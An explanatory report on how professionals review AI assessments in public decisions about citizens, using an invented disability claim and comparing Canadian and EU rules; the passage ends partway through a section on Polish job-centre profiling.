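# Human professional review of AI assessments in public decisions about citizens

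## What is reviewed, by whom and when

Many public decisions about citizens rest on a professional assessment, which is a judgment on a person's case that requires expertise. A doctor judges whether someone is disabled, a social worker whether a child is at risk, and a lawyer whether a claim meets the legal requirements. Some authorities now use AI systems to produce that assessment or a first version of it. These systems range from simple scores and fixed rules to language models that draft text. When the output is used as decision support, an official considers it before deciding. In human professional review, this official or someone else with the right training checks the output.

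The *ADM impact assessment* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reports evidence that organisations involve people inconsistently in automated decision-making (ADM). *Humans in the lead* (2026), from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, asks for human review that is "timely, meaningful, and competent". A single case makes it easier to see what those adjectives require in practice.

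### One disability claim, from evidence to appeal

Anna, an invented claimant, is 47, has cleaned hospital wards for twenty years, and has rheumatoid arthritis and depression. She applies for a benefit that the law grants to people whose illness keeps them from any regular work. Her evidence is a form about her daily life, a letter from her family doctor and two reports from a rheumatologist. The rheumatologist found her grip close to normal in March, a good month, but in October, during a flare, he described swollen hands and three hours of stiffness every morning.

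The authority's AI system processes the file and outputs an assessment, with 84% confidence, that Anna can do light seated work and does not meet the criteria. A short explanation cites the March report.

A caseworker opens the case and sees that Anna has filled in every field, both reports are there, and the quotation from March is accurate. If the caseworker checks only these things, she will accept the assessment. A rheumatologist would want to know how often the flares come, whether any employer could use someone who cannot hold a pen until eleven on an unpredictable number of mornings, and what the depression adds. The answers might still show that Anna can work, but the authority refuses her claim without anyone having asked these questions.

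If Anna appeals, a tribunal might hear her eight months later, with a new letter from the specialist, and find in her favour. She would still have gone eight months without the money. If she is too tired to appeal, the refusal stands and nobody at the authority learns that anything was wrong with it.

### What makes an assessment professional

Checking whether Anna has paid enough contributions for her claim doesn't require a professional, because anyone can apply the same fixed rule to the same number. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on the UK's main data protection law, draws a similar distinction. A system makes a decision of its own when it evaluates, on the basis of profiling, whether someone is entitled to a social security benefit, but not when it rejects a type of payment card because a manager had already decided not to accept it.

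Whether Anna can work is a question of the second kind, because the evidence conflicts and the legal test is open-ended. Real statutes are worded much like the invented one. The Danish Standards specification *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives an example based on section 42 of the Danish Social Services Act, which compensates parents for lost earnings when they care at home for a child with a significant and permanent disability. The municipality pays only if home care is a "necessary" consequence of the disability and it is "most appropriate" for the mother or father to provide it, and neither condition can be settled by a field on a form.

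So a reviewer has to go back to the evidence, look for what the AI output leaves out, and judge whether the conclusion follows under the legal test. In *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, tells agencies to consider two checks: whether a decision would survive before a higher tribunal, and whether the official reasoned properly. A refusal of Anna's claim might be correct but fail the second check because it rests on half of her medical evidence. The same shortcut will produce a wrong refusal for someone else.

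Some relevant information may not be in the file. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's final guidance of July 2025 calls on human assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Respondents to the earlier consultation had said that human insight protects dignity and makes exceptions to a rule possible, according to the regulator's *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025).

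Professionals disagree with one another. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) cites US data in which the outcome of Social Security disability claims differed markedly from one official to the next, and uses this as an argument for automation. A reviewer's disagreement with an AI assessment therefore does not by itself show that the assessment is wrong, since a second reviewer might have agreed with it.

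### Who can do the reviewing

The caseworker is the cheapest and fastest reviewer because she already has the file open. She may also know things that are not in the file, for instance that Anna missed two meetings because she could not drive. But she has no medical training, has other files waiting, and sees the AI output before she has formed her own view. The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which researchers have measured in experiments.

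The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* includes a similar case study from recruitment. A manager has been trained to review every candidate's score, but reads the applications that the tool marks green and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Rejected applicants therefore mostly go without the human judgment that successful ones get. If caseworkers treated benefit claims the same way, refused claimants would get the least attention.

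A senior colleague brings experience of many comparable cases and usually has the standing to overrule both the machine and the caseworker. ACUS describes a peer version, in which adjudicators comment on each other's decisions before those decisions are issued. Independence is the weak point, because a senior colleague in the same office works to the same targets. ACUS wants reviewers to be free of pressure from the people whose work they check, which is hard to arrange within one office. It also warns that review before a decision can encroach on the independence of the official who has to make it.

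The obvious choice to review Anna's file is an in-house specialist, a doctor on the authority's staff. The only argument for this option is the doctor's expertise. But doctors cost more than caseworkers, and a few of them serving a large caseload become a bottleneck. A doctor who works only from the file will also know more about arthritis than about Anna.

Internal reviewers, such as caseworkers, senior colleagues and staff doctors, work for the body that makes the decision. External reviewers are other public authorities, academics or private contractors. People who distrust the deciding body tend to favour review by another authority because it has no stake in that body's budget or backlog. However, the other authority needs time to obtain the file, learn the rules of the scheme and send back an answer. Each body may also come to rely on the other. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer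 and colleagues (2026) found a risk of this kind when they applied their template for human oversight to a hiring process. With two designated overseers, responsibility could diffuse until neither really held it.

Private contractors can often recruit reviewers faster than a ministry can, and they quote a price per case, though whether that price is good has to be calculated separately. The common objection is that a firm paid per file gains by reading faster, and that a firm that wants its contract renewed may be slow to report that the client's AI system is poor. Coglianese and Lai warn that when an agency buys AI expertise from a contractor and something goes wrong, people will still hold the agency more responsible than the contractor. They do not discuss contractors that review cases, but the warning seems to apply to them too.

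### One case or the whole system, before the decision or after it

Everything so far concerns case-level review, in which a person checks the AI assessment in an individual case before the authority decides. In system-level review, experts test, sample or audit the AI system as a whole. Gaube and colleagues draw much the same distinction between real-time oversight, which corrects a single output, as when a radiologist amends one patient's report, and systemic oversight, which works on aggregate data and leads to retraining or redesign. They add compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties.

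Neither level can replace the other. A doctor who corrects Anna's assessment sees a single mistake about one flare. An analyst who compares two thousand files might discover that the system regularly underrates illnesses that come and go, which no single reviewer is well placed to notice. But by then the authority has already refused many of those people, and the discovery helps Anna only if somebody reopens her case. Coglianese and Lai suggest running a new system alongside human decision-makers for a while, which lets analysts compare the two before anyone depends on the system's output. They also advise validating the system early, before human expertise is irreversibly lost. Reviewers learn by doing assessments themselves, so an authority that stops doing them by hand will eventually run short of people able to check them.

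Large authorities cannot afford a thorough look at everything, so many consider selective review, in which only some cases go to a reviewer. ACUS goes through the ways of choosing:

- Reviewing every case suits an agency with few of them and is impractical at high volume.
- Random sampling copes with volume, but reviewers spend much of their time on files with nothing wrong.
- Stratified sampling draws extra cases with chosen features, such as fluctuating illness, and can systematically miss problems of other kinds.
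- Targeted selection goes straight to known trouble spots and has the same blindness to unknown ones.

ACUS wrote this about the quality of human decisions, but the trade-offs apply at least as much to AI assessments. In the UK, the ICO takes the view in its consultation draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), that spot checks do not amount to meaningful human involvement, because unchecked cases remain fully automated. The ICO intends the draft to feed into a statutory code of practice.

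The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human involvement, which happens while the authority can still change the outcome, from human intervention, which a person requests after a fully automated decision. An appeal also comes afterwards, and it checks only decisions that people challenge, which takes energy, advice and some hope of winning. ACUS cautions agencies against judging quality by appeals alone, since appealed cases may not be representative. The US Social Security Administration addresses this by having its administrative appeals judges review a selective sample of decisions that nobody appealed, as a post on the law blog Notice & Comment explains.

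### Three degrees of human involvement

How much review a process needs depends on how much of the work the authority leaves to the machine. Danish Standards provides a scale in its specification, DS/PAS 2500-2, which covers AI in public case management and dates from 2020, with an English edition from 2025. A PAS is a publicly available specification. It contains recommendations and a checklist, and authorities are free to ignore it. The three degrees are:

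- Human-centred: the system requires human involvement, for example because a person provides part of the data or is responsible for carrying out the decision.
- Human-monitored: the system operates independently while a person watches and intervenes when necessary.
- Autonomous: the system operates without human involvement.

Danish Standards uses "decision support" for all three categories, so the term there includes automating the decision. The top category, human-centred, would seem to include a system where a caseworker merely types in Anna's diagnosis, yet the ICO holds that a process in which people only enter data can still be fully automated. Coglianese and Lai draw a sharper distinction based on what happens if the official does nothing. The AI output may be an input to a decision that a person still has to make, a default that stands unless somebody overrides it, or the final decision.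 Anna's caseworker formally made the decision, but in effect she was letting a default stand.

In its worked example on lost earnings, Danish Standards describes what the parties might want, and says these are illustrations, not survey answers. The imagined citizen wants a person to decide unusual cases but prefers that no person decide standard ones, meaning those with many precedents. The imagined authority worries that caseworkers will not question the system's recommendations when they should. The citizen's wish requires somebody, or the system, to sort the standard cases from the unusual ones before a reviewer sees them, a difficulty the example leaves unresolved. Anna's case, for instance, looks standard on the March report alone.

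### Why the override rate is not enough

Managers can learn almost nothing about whether review works from the override rate, the share of AI assessments that reviewers change, unless they also know whether reviewers changed the right ones. Managers often look at this rate first, and it is easy to count.

Suppose an AI system gets 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no assessments wrong. An override rate of 5% means that reviewers changed 50 assessments, which may have been the 50 wrong ones or 50 correct ones.

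| What the reviewer does | Wrong assessments corrected | Correct assessments changed | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50 |
| Corrects every error | 50 | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| Is right in half of the changes | 25 | 25 | 5% | 50 |
| Changes only correct assessments | 0 | 50 | 5% | 100 |

If the system makes E errors and reviewers make R changes, of which h correct an error, the number of wrong decisions left is E + R − 2h. Review therefore reduces errors only when more than half of the changes correct an error. A reviewer who changed 50 decisions chosen at random would on average correct 2.5 errors and leave 95 wrong decisions, almost twice the 50 that would remain without review.

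Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task, a term from the psychology of perception for telling a signal from noise. This suggests measuring two things: the share of wrong assessments that the reviewer catches, and the share of correct ones that she changes by mistake. The best reviewer in the table catches 100% and mistakenly changes 0%, while the worst catches 0% and mistakenly changes about 5.3% (50 of 950). Both figures still count all errors equally, whereas Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Wrongly refusing Anna her only income does more harm than a small overpayment.

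Computing either figure requires knowing which assessments were wrong. An authority can have specialists reassess a sample without seeing the AI output, though they will sometimes disagree with each other. It can also plant errors. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025), the regulator's consultation draft recommended tests with deliberately wrong data or outputs, and treated the rate at which assessors reject the output as a starting point for further investigation.

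The rate has some use as a warning sign. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the ICO's view that decisions may count as fully automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they assessed its output. The ICO now also notes that frequent changes to decisions after people challenge them may point to faults in the system. Either interpretation has to be checked against the case files.

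### Four questions about any reviewer

ACUS, the ICO, and Gaube and colleagues approach review from the perspectives of administrative procedure, data protection and psychology respectively. Their requirements overlap a good deal and can be summarised as four questions to ask about any review.

1. Does the reviewer know the subject? For Anna that means rheumatology and the legal test for work capacity, and the same person may not have both.
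2. Does the reviewer understand the system? The ICO asks for training in its logic, outputs, limitations and risks. A doctor who knows that the system tends to cite the most optimistic report will read the other one first.
3. Does the reviewer have the time and the evidence? Ten minutes with a summary that the AI system wrote is a check on the summary. The reviewer needs the original reports, and enough of the working day to read them.
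4. Can the reviewer disagree? Formal power to change the outcome is the minimum. Reviewers also need confidence that nobody will penalise them for using it, a condition the ICO set in 2019. A target for closed cases can defeat it without anyone forbidding anything.

A reviewer who fails on one of these cannot make up for it with the others. The staff doctor cannot use her expertise in four minutes per file, and the caseworker may miss what the October report implies even with a free afternoon. Respondents to the Dutch Data Protection Authority asked how an organisation can avoid making the reviewer responsible for the whole decision process. That risk is greatest where the answer to the third or fourth question is no, because the reviewer's name is then on a decision she had no real chance to change.

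## Legal requirements in Canada and the European Union

Canada and the European Union both regulate AI systems that assess citizens' claims, and both call for human involvement. Canada's federal government requires outside experts to examine most systems before launch, with more than one expert for the riskiest. EU law focuses instead on the person who works with the system's output, and on whether that person has a real part in the decision.

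### How a Canadian department arrives at a level

The main Canadian text is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government launched it in 2019 and amended it on 24 June 2025 after a fourth review, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. It is a policy instrument, not a statute, so a department that breaches it answers to the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee in charge of spending and administration.

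The directive binds about 97 federal institutions. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department has to comply even if an officer makes the final decision, as long as the system gives that officer a score, a recommendation or a summary. Fixed rules and generative AI both count if they replace or assist judgment, but a program that turns away applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that age does not. The directive would clearly cover Anna's system. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of its founding statute, and systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them. Child protection is mostly a provincial matter in Canada, so a score for children at risk would normally not be covered either.

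The Algorithmic Impact Assessment determines how much control a system needs. It is a questionnaire that the department fills in about its own project at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The percentage score puts the system in one of four levels.

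| Level | Score | Who makes the final decision | Peer review before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (little to no impact) | 0–25% | The system may decide alone | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | The system may decide alone | At least one expert |
| III (high) | 51–75% | A human | At least one expert |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | A human | At least two experts |

Suppose a federal department gives Anna's system 95 of the 169 risk points. That is 56%, or Level III, so a human has to make the final decision. If the department also earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The score falls to about 81 points, or 48%, which is Level II, and the department may then let the system refuse Anna without anyone opening her file. The department earns mitigation points for consultations, data checks, audit trails, an appeal process and privacy measures.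 These are all worth having, but none of them involves reading the evidence in a person's file, such as the rheumatologist's October report.

Questions about the data account for up to 55 points and questions about the impact on people for up to 52, while the type of decision adds at most 8. A system with the maximum score for impact and decision type, and zero elsewhere, would reach only 36%, which is Level II. No real system would score this way, but the example shows that the level measures the risk of an automation project as a whole, and the harm to a wrongly refused claimant is only one part of that risk.

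Oddly, a department that cannot answer a question is also told to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it is unsure about, but for risk questions it treats ignorance as low risk. A department that has never checked how its system performs for people with fluctuating illnesses could therefore get a lower level than one that checked and found a problem.

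### What the human has to do at Levels III and IV

The 2023 text of the directive required "specific human intervention points" in the process and a final decision by a human. Anna's caseworker would have satisfied this simply by accepting the assessment.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of proposals that preceded the 2025 amendments, would have humans at Levels III and IV review the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness", with the power to override them. Departments would also document overrides, complaints and unexpected impacts, and use these records to find and correct faults.

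Training requirements also rise with the level. Under the 2023 text, Level I required no training, Level II required documentation on the system's design, Level III required a course, and Level IV required recurring courses and a means of verifying that employees had completed them. The 2024 proposals replace this with training for each role at every level, which becomes recurring and more technical at Levels III and IV. Both versions require training about the system, so an officer could complete all of it without learning, for example, how three hours of morning stiffness affects a working day.

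### Peer review of the system

Canada's peer review is an external, system-level review. At Levels II and III the department may choose its expert from these groups:

- experts from a federal, provincial, territorial or municipal government institution
- faculty members of a university or college
- researchers from a relevant non-governmental organisation
- a contracted vendor with a relevant specialisation
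- a data and automation advisory board that the Treasury Board Secretariat specifies

The 2023 text is stricter about government experts at Level IV, who must come from the National Research Council, Statistics Canada or the Communications Security Establishment, the country's signals intelligence agency. At every level that needs a review, it also lets the department publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead. The 2024 proposals omit that option, which is probably an improvement, since a journal's referees would judge a paper and not a department's readiness to use the system on claimants.

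The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* defines a qualified expert, which most oversight rules do not. Reviewers need at least five years of relevant work experience, or a combination of education and experience that the department accepts instead. Their expertise should cover both a technical field, such as machine learning or statistics, and an ethical one, such as privacy or public policy. The guide strongly recommends several reviewers, because one person rarely has both.

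Suppose the department commissions a review of Anna's system at Level III and picks a professor of statistics and a researcher on disability policy. They first check the department's answers to the questionnaire. If they find a discrepancy that calls for an updated assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with it, because a wrong level would mean the wrong requirements. This check is the main protection against a department scoring itself too generously. They then review data quality, fairness, privacy, security, the model, risk management and several other areas, using documents and, where possible, access to the model. They do not have to replicate its outputs. The review might take one to three months.

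If the two reviewers are good, they will ask how accurate the system is for different groups of claimants, which might reveal the problem with illnesses that come and go. But someone has to think of treating claimants with these illnesses as a group. A rheumatologist or an experienced disability assessor would do so at once. The department could add one, because the guide does not limit expertise to the technical and ethical fields. The guide also recommends consulting people from affected groups where possible, but it does not call for anyone from the profession whose judgment the system replaces.

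The reviewers then write a report that separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. The department responds with corrective actions or with reasons for rejecting a recommendation, and the senior official responsible for the program considers both the report and the response before launch. The reviewers can't block the launch. Their leverage comes from publication, because the department must publish the complete review or a plain-language summary, in English and French, before it starts using the system. At Level IV there must be two independent reports. The department is encouraged but not required to publish its response, and if it doesn't, readers can't tell what changed after the experts' criticism.

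A British case suggests what can happen when reviewers lack such leverage. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, describes how the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but encountered non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Canadian reviewers also lack that power, but a department cannot completely hide the reviewers' findings.

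The guide treats payment, institutional affiliation and earlier work on the project as possible conflicts of interest, and it advises departments not to use a reviewer whose conflict they cannot mitigate. It also warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems, since each may be too lenient. Contracted vendors can still be reviewers, but payment should be fair and documented, and should go to the reviewer's institution where possible. Even with these safeguards, the department under review selects the reviewer.

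Canada's federal AI register describes AI systems in more detail than the people who use them. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono et al., 2026) analysed all 409 entries in the register, which was released in November 2025. The entries cover 42 departments and agencies, and 86% of the systems serve internal purposes. The fields listed in the paper include each system's capabilities, data sources, developer and vendor, but nothing about who checks the output or what training they have. *Bureaucratic Silences* concludes that the register systematically obscures the discretion and training needed to run the systems. The paper examined the register and not the departments, so good review may well take place without being recorded there.

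### Which public uses the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies most of its duties to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the high-risk areas, many of which are public functions. The entry closest to Anna covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Others cover the triage of emergency calls and patients, the examination of asylum, visa and residence applications, admission to education, several kinds of police assessment, and help for judges in researching facts and law. Annex III has no separate entry for child protection, so an authority that scores families for risk would have to work out whether it is evaluating eligibility for a public service, which isn't obvious.

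A listed system can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task for a human assessment. The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, which includes evaluating their health or performance at work. Anna's system does this, so it cannot be exempt. A tool that only summarized her medical reports for the caseworker might qualify as preparatory, although its summary could just as easily leave out October. In Canada the same tool would fall under the directive. *EU AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the European Commission has released draft guidelines on classification that also deal with the role of human oversight. These guidelines may settle some of these cases.

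The Act also excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, because they do not meet its definition of AI. Such systems can seriously harm benefit claimants, and Canada's directive covers them if the rules replace human judgment.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act. The European Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). The new date for systems in Annex III is 2 December 2027, which Leaseurope, the European leasing industry federation, had described as the latest possible date under the original proposal. A major reason for the delay was slow work on technical standards, many of which, including those on human oversight, are now expected by late 2026, according to Morgan Lewis'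 *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026).

### Articles 14 and 26: the person who oversees the system

The EU AI Act splits responsibility for oversight between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. An authority that builds its own system is both.

Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider, who has to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

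- understand the system's capacities and limitations and notice when something goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The list sets out what the design must make possible. A provider complies by supplying good documentation, a readable interface and a working override button, even if no one presses it. The item on automation bias is the oddest, because people can be aware of a bias and still be affected by it. Ben Green, a US policy scholar, has criticised oversight rules more generally for relying on abilities that people may not have.

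Article 26 requires the deployer, here the benefits authority, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These terms match three of the four questions about a reviewer fairly well: knowledge of the subject or the system, the power to disagree, and (if "support" is read generously) time and access to the evidence. But the Act doesn't define them. A recital, which explains the law but isn't binding, describes competence as "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy", which suggests that the drafters were thinking more of knowledge about AI than of knowledge about medicine or social work. The deployer also remains free to organise its own staff.

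The authority can make a good case that Anna's caseworker is a lawful overseer if it has trained her in the system and she is allowed to change the outcome. A claimant's lawyer would answer that the "necessary" competence depends on the task, which here is judging medical evidence, and that the caseworker cannot do this. I find nothing in the text that rules out this reading.

 No court has yet had to choose between the two readings.

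The Act requires more than one reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as using a camera to match faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks that someone is who they claim to be.

Requiring two officers to confirm each match reduces false confirmations but also causes more true matches to be rejected. If each officer wrongly confirms 40% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both confirm only 16%. If each also wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, at least one of them rejects 19%. In practice their mistakes will not be fully independent, because both officers look at the same blurred image and know what the system concluded, so the reduction in false confirmations will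 be smaller.

The two-person rule has large exceptions. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and these are the fields in which authorities have most reason to use remote identification. The rule also does not cover benefits, where one caseworker is enough even for a decision that costs someone their only income for eight months. The risk of wrongful arrest after a false match explains the extra care for remote identification, but losing that income is also serious.

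### When a human step is too thin

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018, so authorities have duties under it regardless of when the AI Act applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a disability benefit has legal effects, so whether Article 22 covers a refusal depends mainly on whether it was based solely on automated processing.

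If the caseworker's involvement is real, Article 22 does not apply. Otherwise, the authority must base the decision on a contract, the person's explicit consent, or a law that authorises such decisions and contains suitable safeguards. A benefits authority will usually need such a law. Article 22 expressly guarantees human intervention on request only for decisions based on a contract or consent. For decisions based on a law, the legislature chooses the safeguards, and only a recital mentions human intervention. The rules are stricter for health data such as Anna's, which can be used only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

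Joint guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Regulators have since built on this test. For instance, the consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks meaningful human intervention. Anna's caseworker would probably fall short of this standard, since she had the October report in front of her and did not consider it.

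The Court of Justice of the EU addressed a related question in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only a general explanation, citing trade secrecy. She complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse and then went to court. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

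The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about the contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score to the woman, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know that logic.

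The ruling matters for review because it means an assessment can count as an automated decision even when a person takes the final step. Suppose a private contractor's system had assessed Anna, and the authority followed its assessments in nearly every case. By the Court's reasoning, the contractor would already have made an automated decision, even though an official signed the letter. The Court was dealing with contracts, so applying its reasoning to benefits is an extension, but without it a benefit claimant would face the same gap in protection.

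The judges did not define "strongly". Following the system's output in almost 100% of cases is apparently enough, but it is unclear whether 80% would be. A high agreement rate is the same thing as a low override rate, so it cannot show whether decisions rely too strongly on the system either. To stay outside Article 22, an authority whose reviewers almost always agree with the system would want records of what they examined and why they agreed.

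Where officials rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the European Data Protection Supervisor wants the authority to presume that the decision is automated and treat the system as if it operated alone. Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the score. It is unclear whether they deferred to the score or agreed with it, because we don't know what they would have decided on their own. The presumption still seems sensible because it puts the burden of proof on the authority, which has the files.

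On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of the rule, Article 22, with new Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive approach based on safeguards. Whether a decision falls under the rules still depends on whether human involvement in it is meaningful. The ICO's draft guidance on the new articles was open for consultation until 29 May 2026, and the law firm Hogan Lovells expected the final version that summer.

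### What regulators expect of a reviewer

The main things the ICO and the Dutch regulator ask for are much the same as those covered by the four questions about a reviewer. In a resolution, the Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international forum of data protection authorities, cites an earlier call for organisations to name a responsible person who can start an evaluation of the decision process. That person would help someone like Anna, who doesn't know whom to ask.

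The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives the most detailed list. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and does not bind national authorities, but it replaces vague adjectives with specific measures that an office can check. To give operators enough time, it proposes a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and breaks after demanding decisions. To give them authority, it proposes that the job description state that the operator may override the system, and that operators be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a general fault.

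For decisions with legal effects, at least two people should oversee the case independently, with a documented way of resolving disagreements. This would extend the two-person rule, which the AI Act reserves for biometric identification, to decisions such as the withdrawal of funds. Applying it to every disability claim would roughly double the reviewers' work, so an authority would be tempted to weaken it by letting the second person read the first person's conclusion.

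The checklist also goes further than the laws in testing the reviewers themselves. Institutions should:

- measure the rate at which reviewers detect errors, as well as how often they override
- insert artificial errors from time to time and record how accurately and quickly people respond
- test periodically how people decide without the system
- audit a sample of the decision logs, for example 10%, with both positive and negative outcomes
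- commission an independent audit that includes the operators' role

The Dutch regulator's draft also recommended planting artificial errors, but these only test whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to plant. For example, a reviewer may spot a wrong date of birth every time and still miss an assessment that relies on one good month.

Some of the advice could backfire. Under the checklist, outputs should include confidence scores and plain-language reasons so that people can evaluate them. Anna's caseworker had both, and an 84% confidence score next to an accurate quotation probably made her less inclined to look further. In its 2025 paper, the supervisor says welfare systems should hand over cases they cannot assess reliably, such as those with conflicting income records, but warns that a system may fail to detect its own limits. Conflicting medical reports should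 trigger the same handover, but this can happen only if the system detects the conflict.

Under the checklist, if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes, the institution should also fix the design before putting it into use. If reviewers often have to override a system already in use, the institution should therefore withdraw it rather than treat the overrides as evidence that the safeguard works.

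### Who needs a profession

The Canadian and European rules have different gaps. Canada requires an outside expert to examine Anna's system and tells the department where to find one. The AI Act has no such requirement, and the provider of a benefit system carries out the conformity check itself, without an independent body. An authority that builds its own system can therefore certify its own work. However, the EU requires competence, authority and support for the person who oversees the system in use, while Canada asks for a human decision-maker with some training. Canadian reviewers might find a general weakness before launch but will never see Anna's file, and a European caseworker who sees her file may not know about the weakness.

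Neither regime defines professional qualifications for the person who reviews a case. The closest requirement is Canada's five years of experience in data science or ethics, which applies to the experts who review the system. Under the EDPS checklist, users should be "qualified in the relevant domain", but the proposed measure is an up-to-date list of the competences for each role, which the institution writes itself. A benefits law can separately require a doctor, as some US health insurance rules require a licensed clinician for certain refusals, and the authority then has to read the AI rules together with that law. Without such a provision, neither Canada's directive nor the AI Act clearly requires a doctor.

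Leaving reviewers' qualifications unspecified is defensible, because the same articles have to cover visas, school admissions and disability claims, and no single list of qualifications would fit them all. Requiring every reviewer to hold a professional licence would also be very expensive, and might push authorities towards full automation in countries whose law allows it. But the rules could at least require each authority to state which expertise the assessment called for before the AI system was introduced, and to justify using any reviewer who has less of it. In Anna's case, the authority would have to explain in writing why a person without medical training can check a conclusion about rheumatoid arthritis.

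Checks on the quality of review are equally limited. A deployer under the AI Act must monitor how the system operates and keep its logs for at least six months, and Canadian departments must monitor outcomes and publish information on effectiveness. An authority could use either source to find out how many errors its reviewers catch, but neither set of rules requires it to calculate that figure. The EDPS checklist includes the figure, but the EU institutions to which it is addressed do not have to provide it.

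## Caseworkers checking scores in job centres and child protection

Neither Canada's directive nor EU law prevents an authority from leaving the review of a case to the official who handles it. Job centres in Poland and Denmark did this, and a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania does too, apart from a supervisor's approval. Polish clerks accepted almost every profile the computer proposed, while Danish caseworkers distrusted their tool so much that some ignored it. In Pennsylvania, staff departed from the score more often when it was wrong. The Polish tool added up fixed points, the other two were statistical models built on data about past cases, and none was a language model.

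### How 24 questions produced a Polish profile

From 2014 to 2019, every Polish job centre had to assign each unemployed person to one of three "profiles of assistance". The law required the help to suit the person's needs but did not specify how to determine this. The labour ministry kept the method secret until the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, won access to it in court.

The method turned out to be a simple questionnaire with 24 questions, which Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe in detail in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* The software took eight answers, such as age, sex, education and length of unemployment, from the registration data, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, and a higher total meant lower "employability". The shares in the table come from HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed*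 (2018).

| Points | Profile | Share of unemployed people | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–22 | I | 2% | Mainly job placement, with training or a business subsidy if the office found it justified |
| 23–59 | II | 65% | The widest range, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs |
| 60–155 | III | 33% | No regular programmes, only outsourced services and two optional schemes that offices rarely ran |

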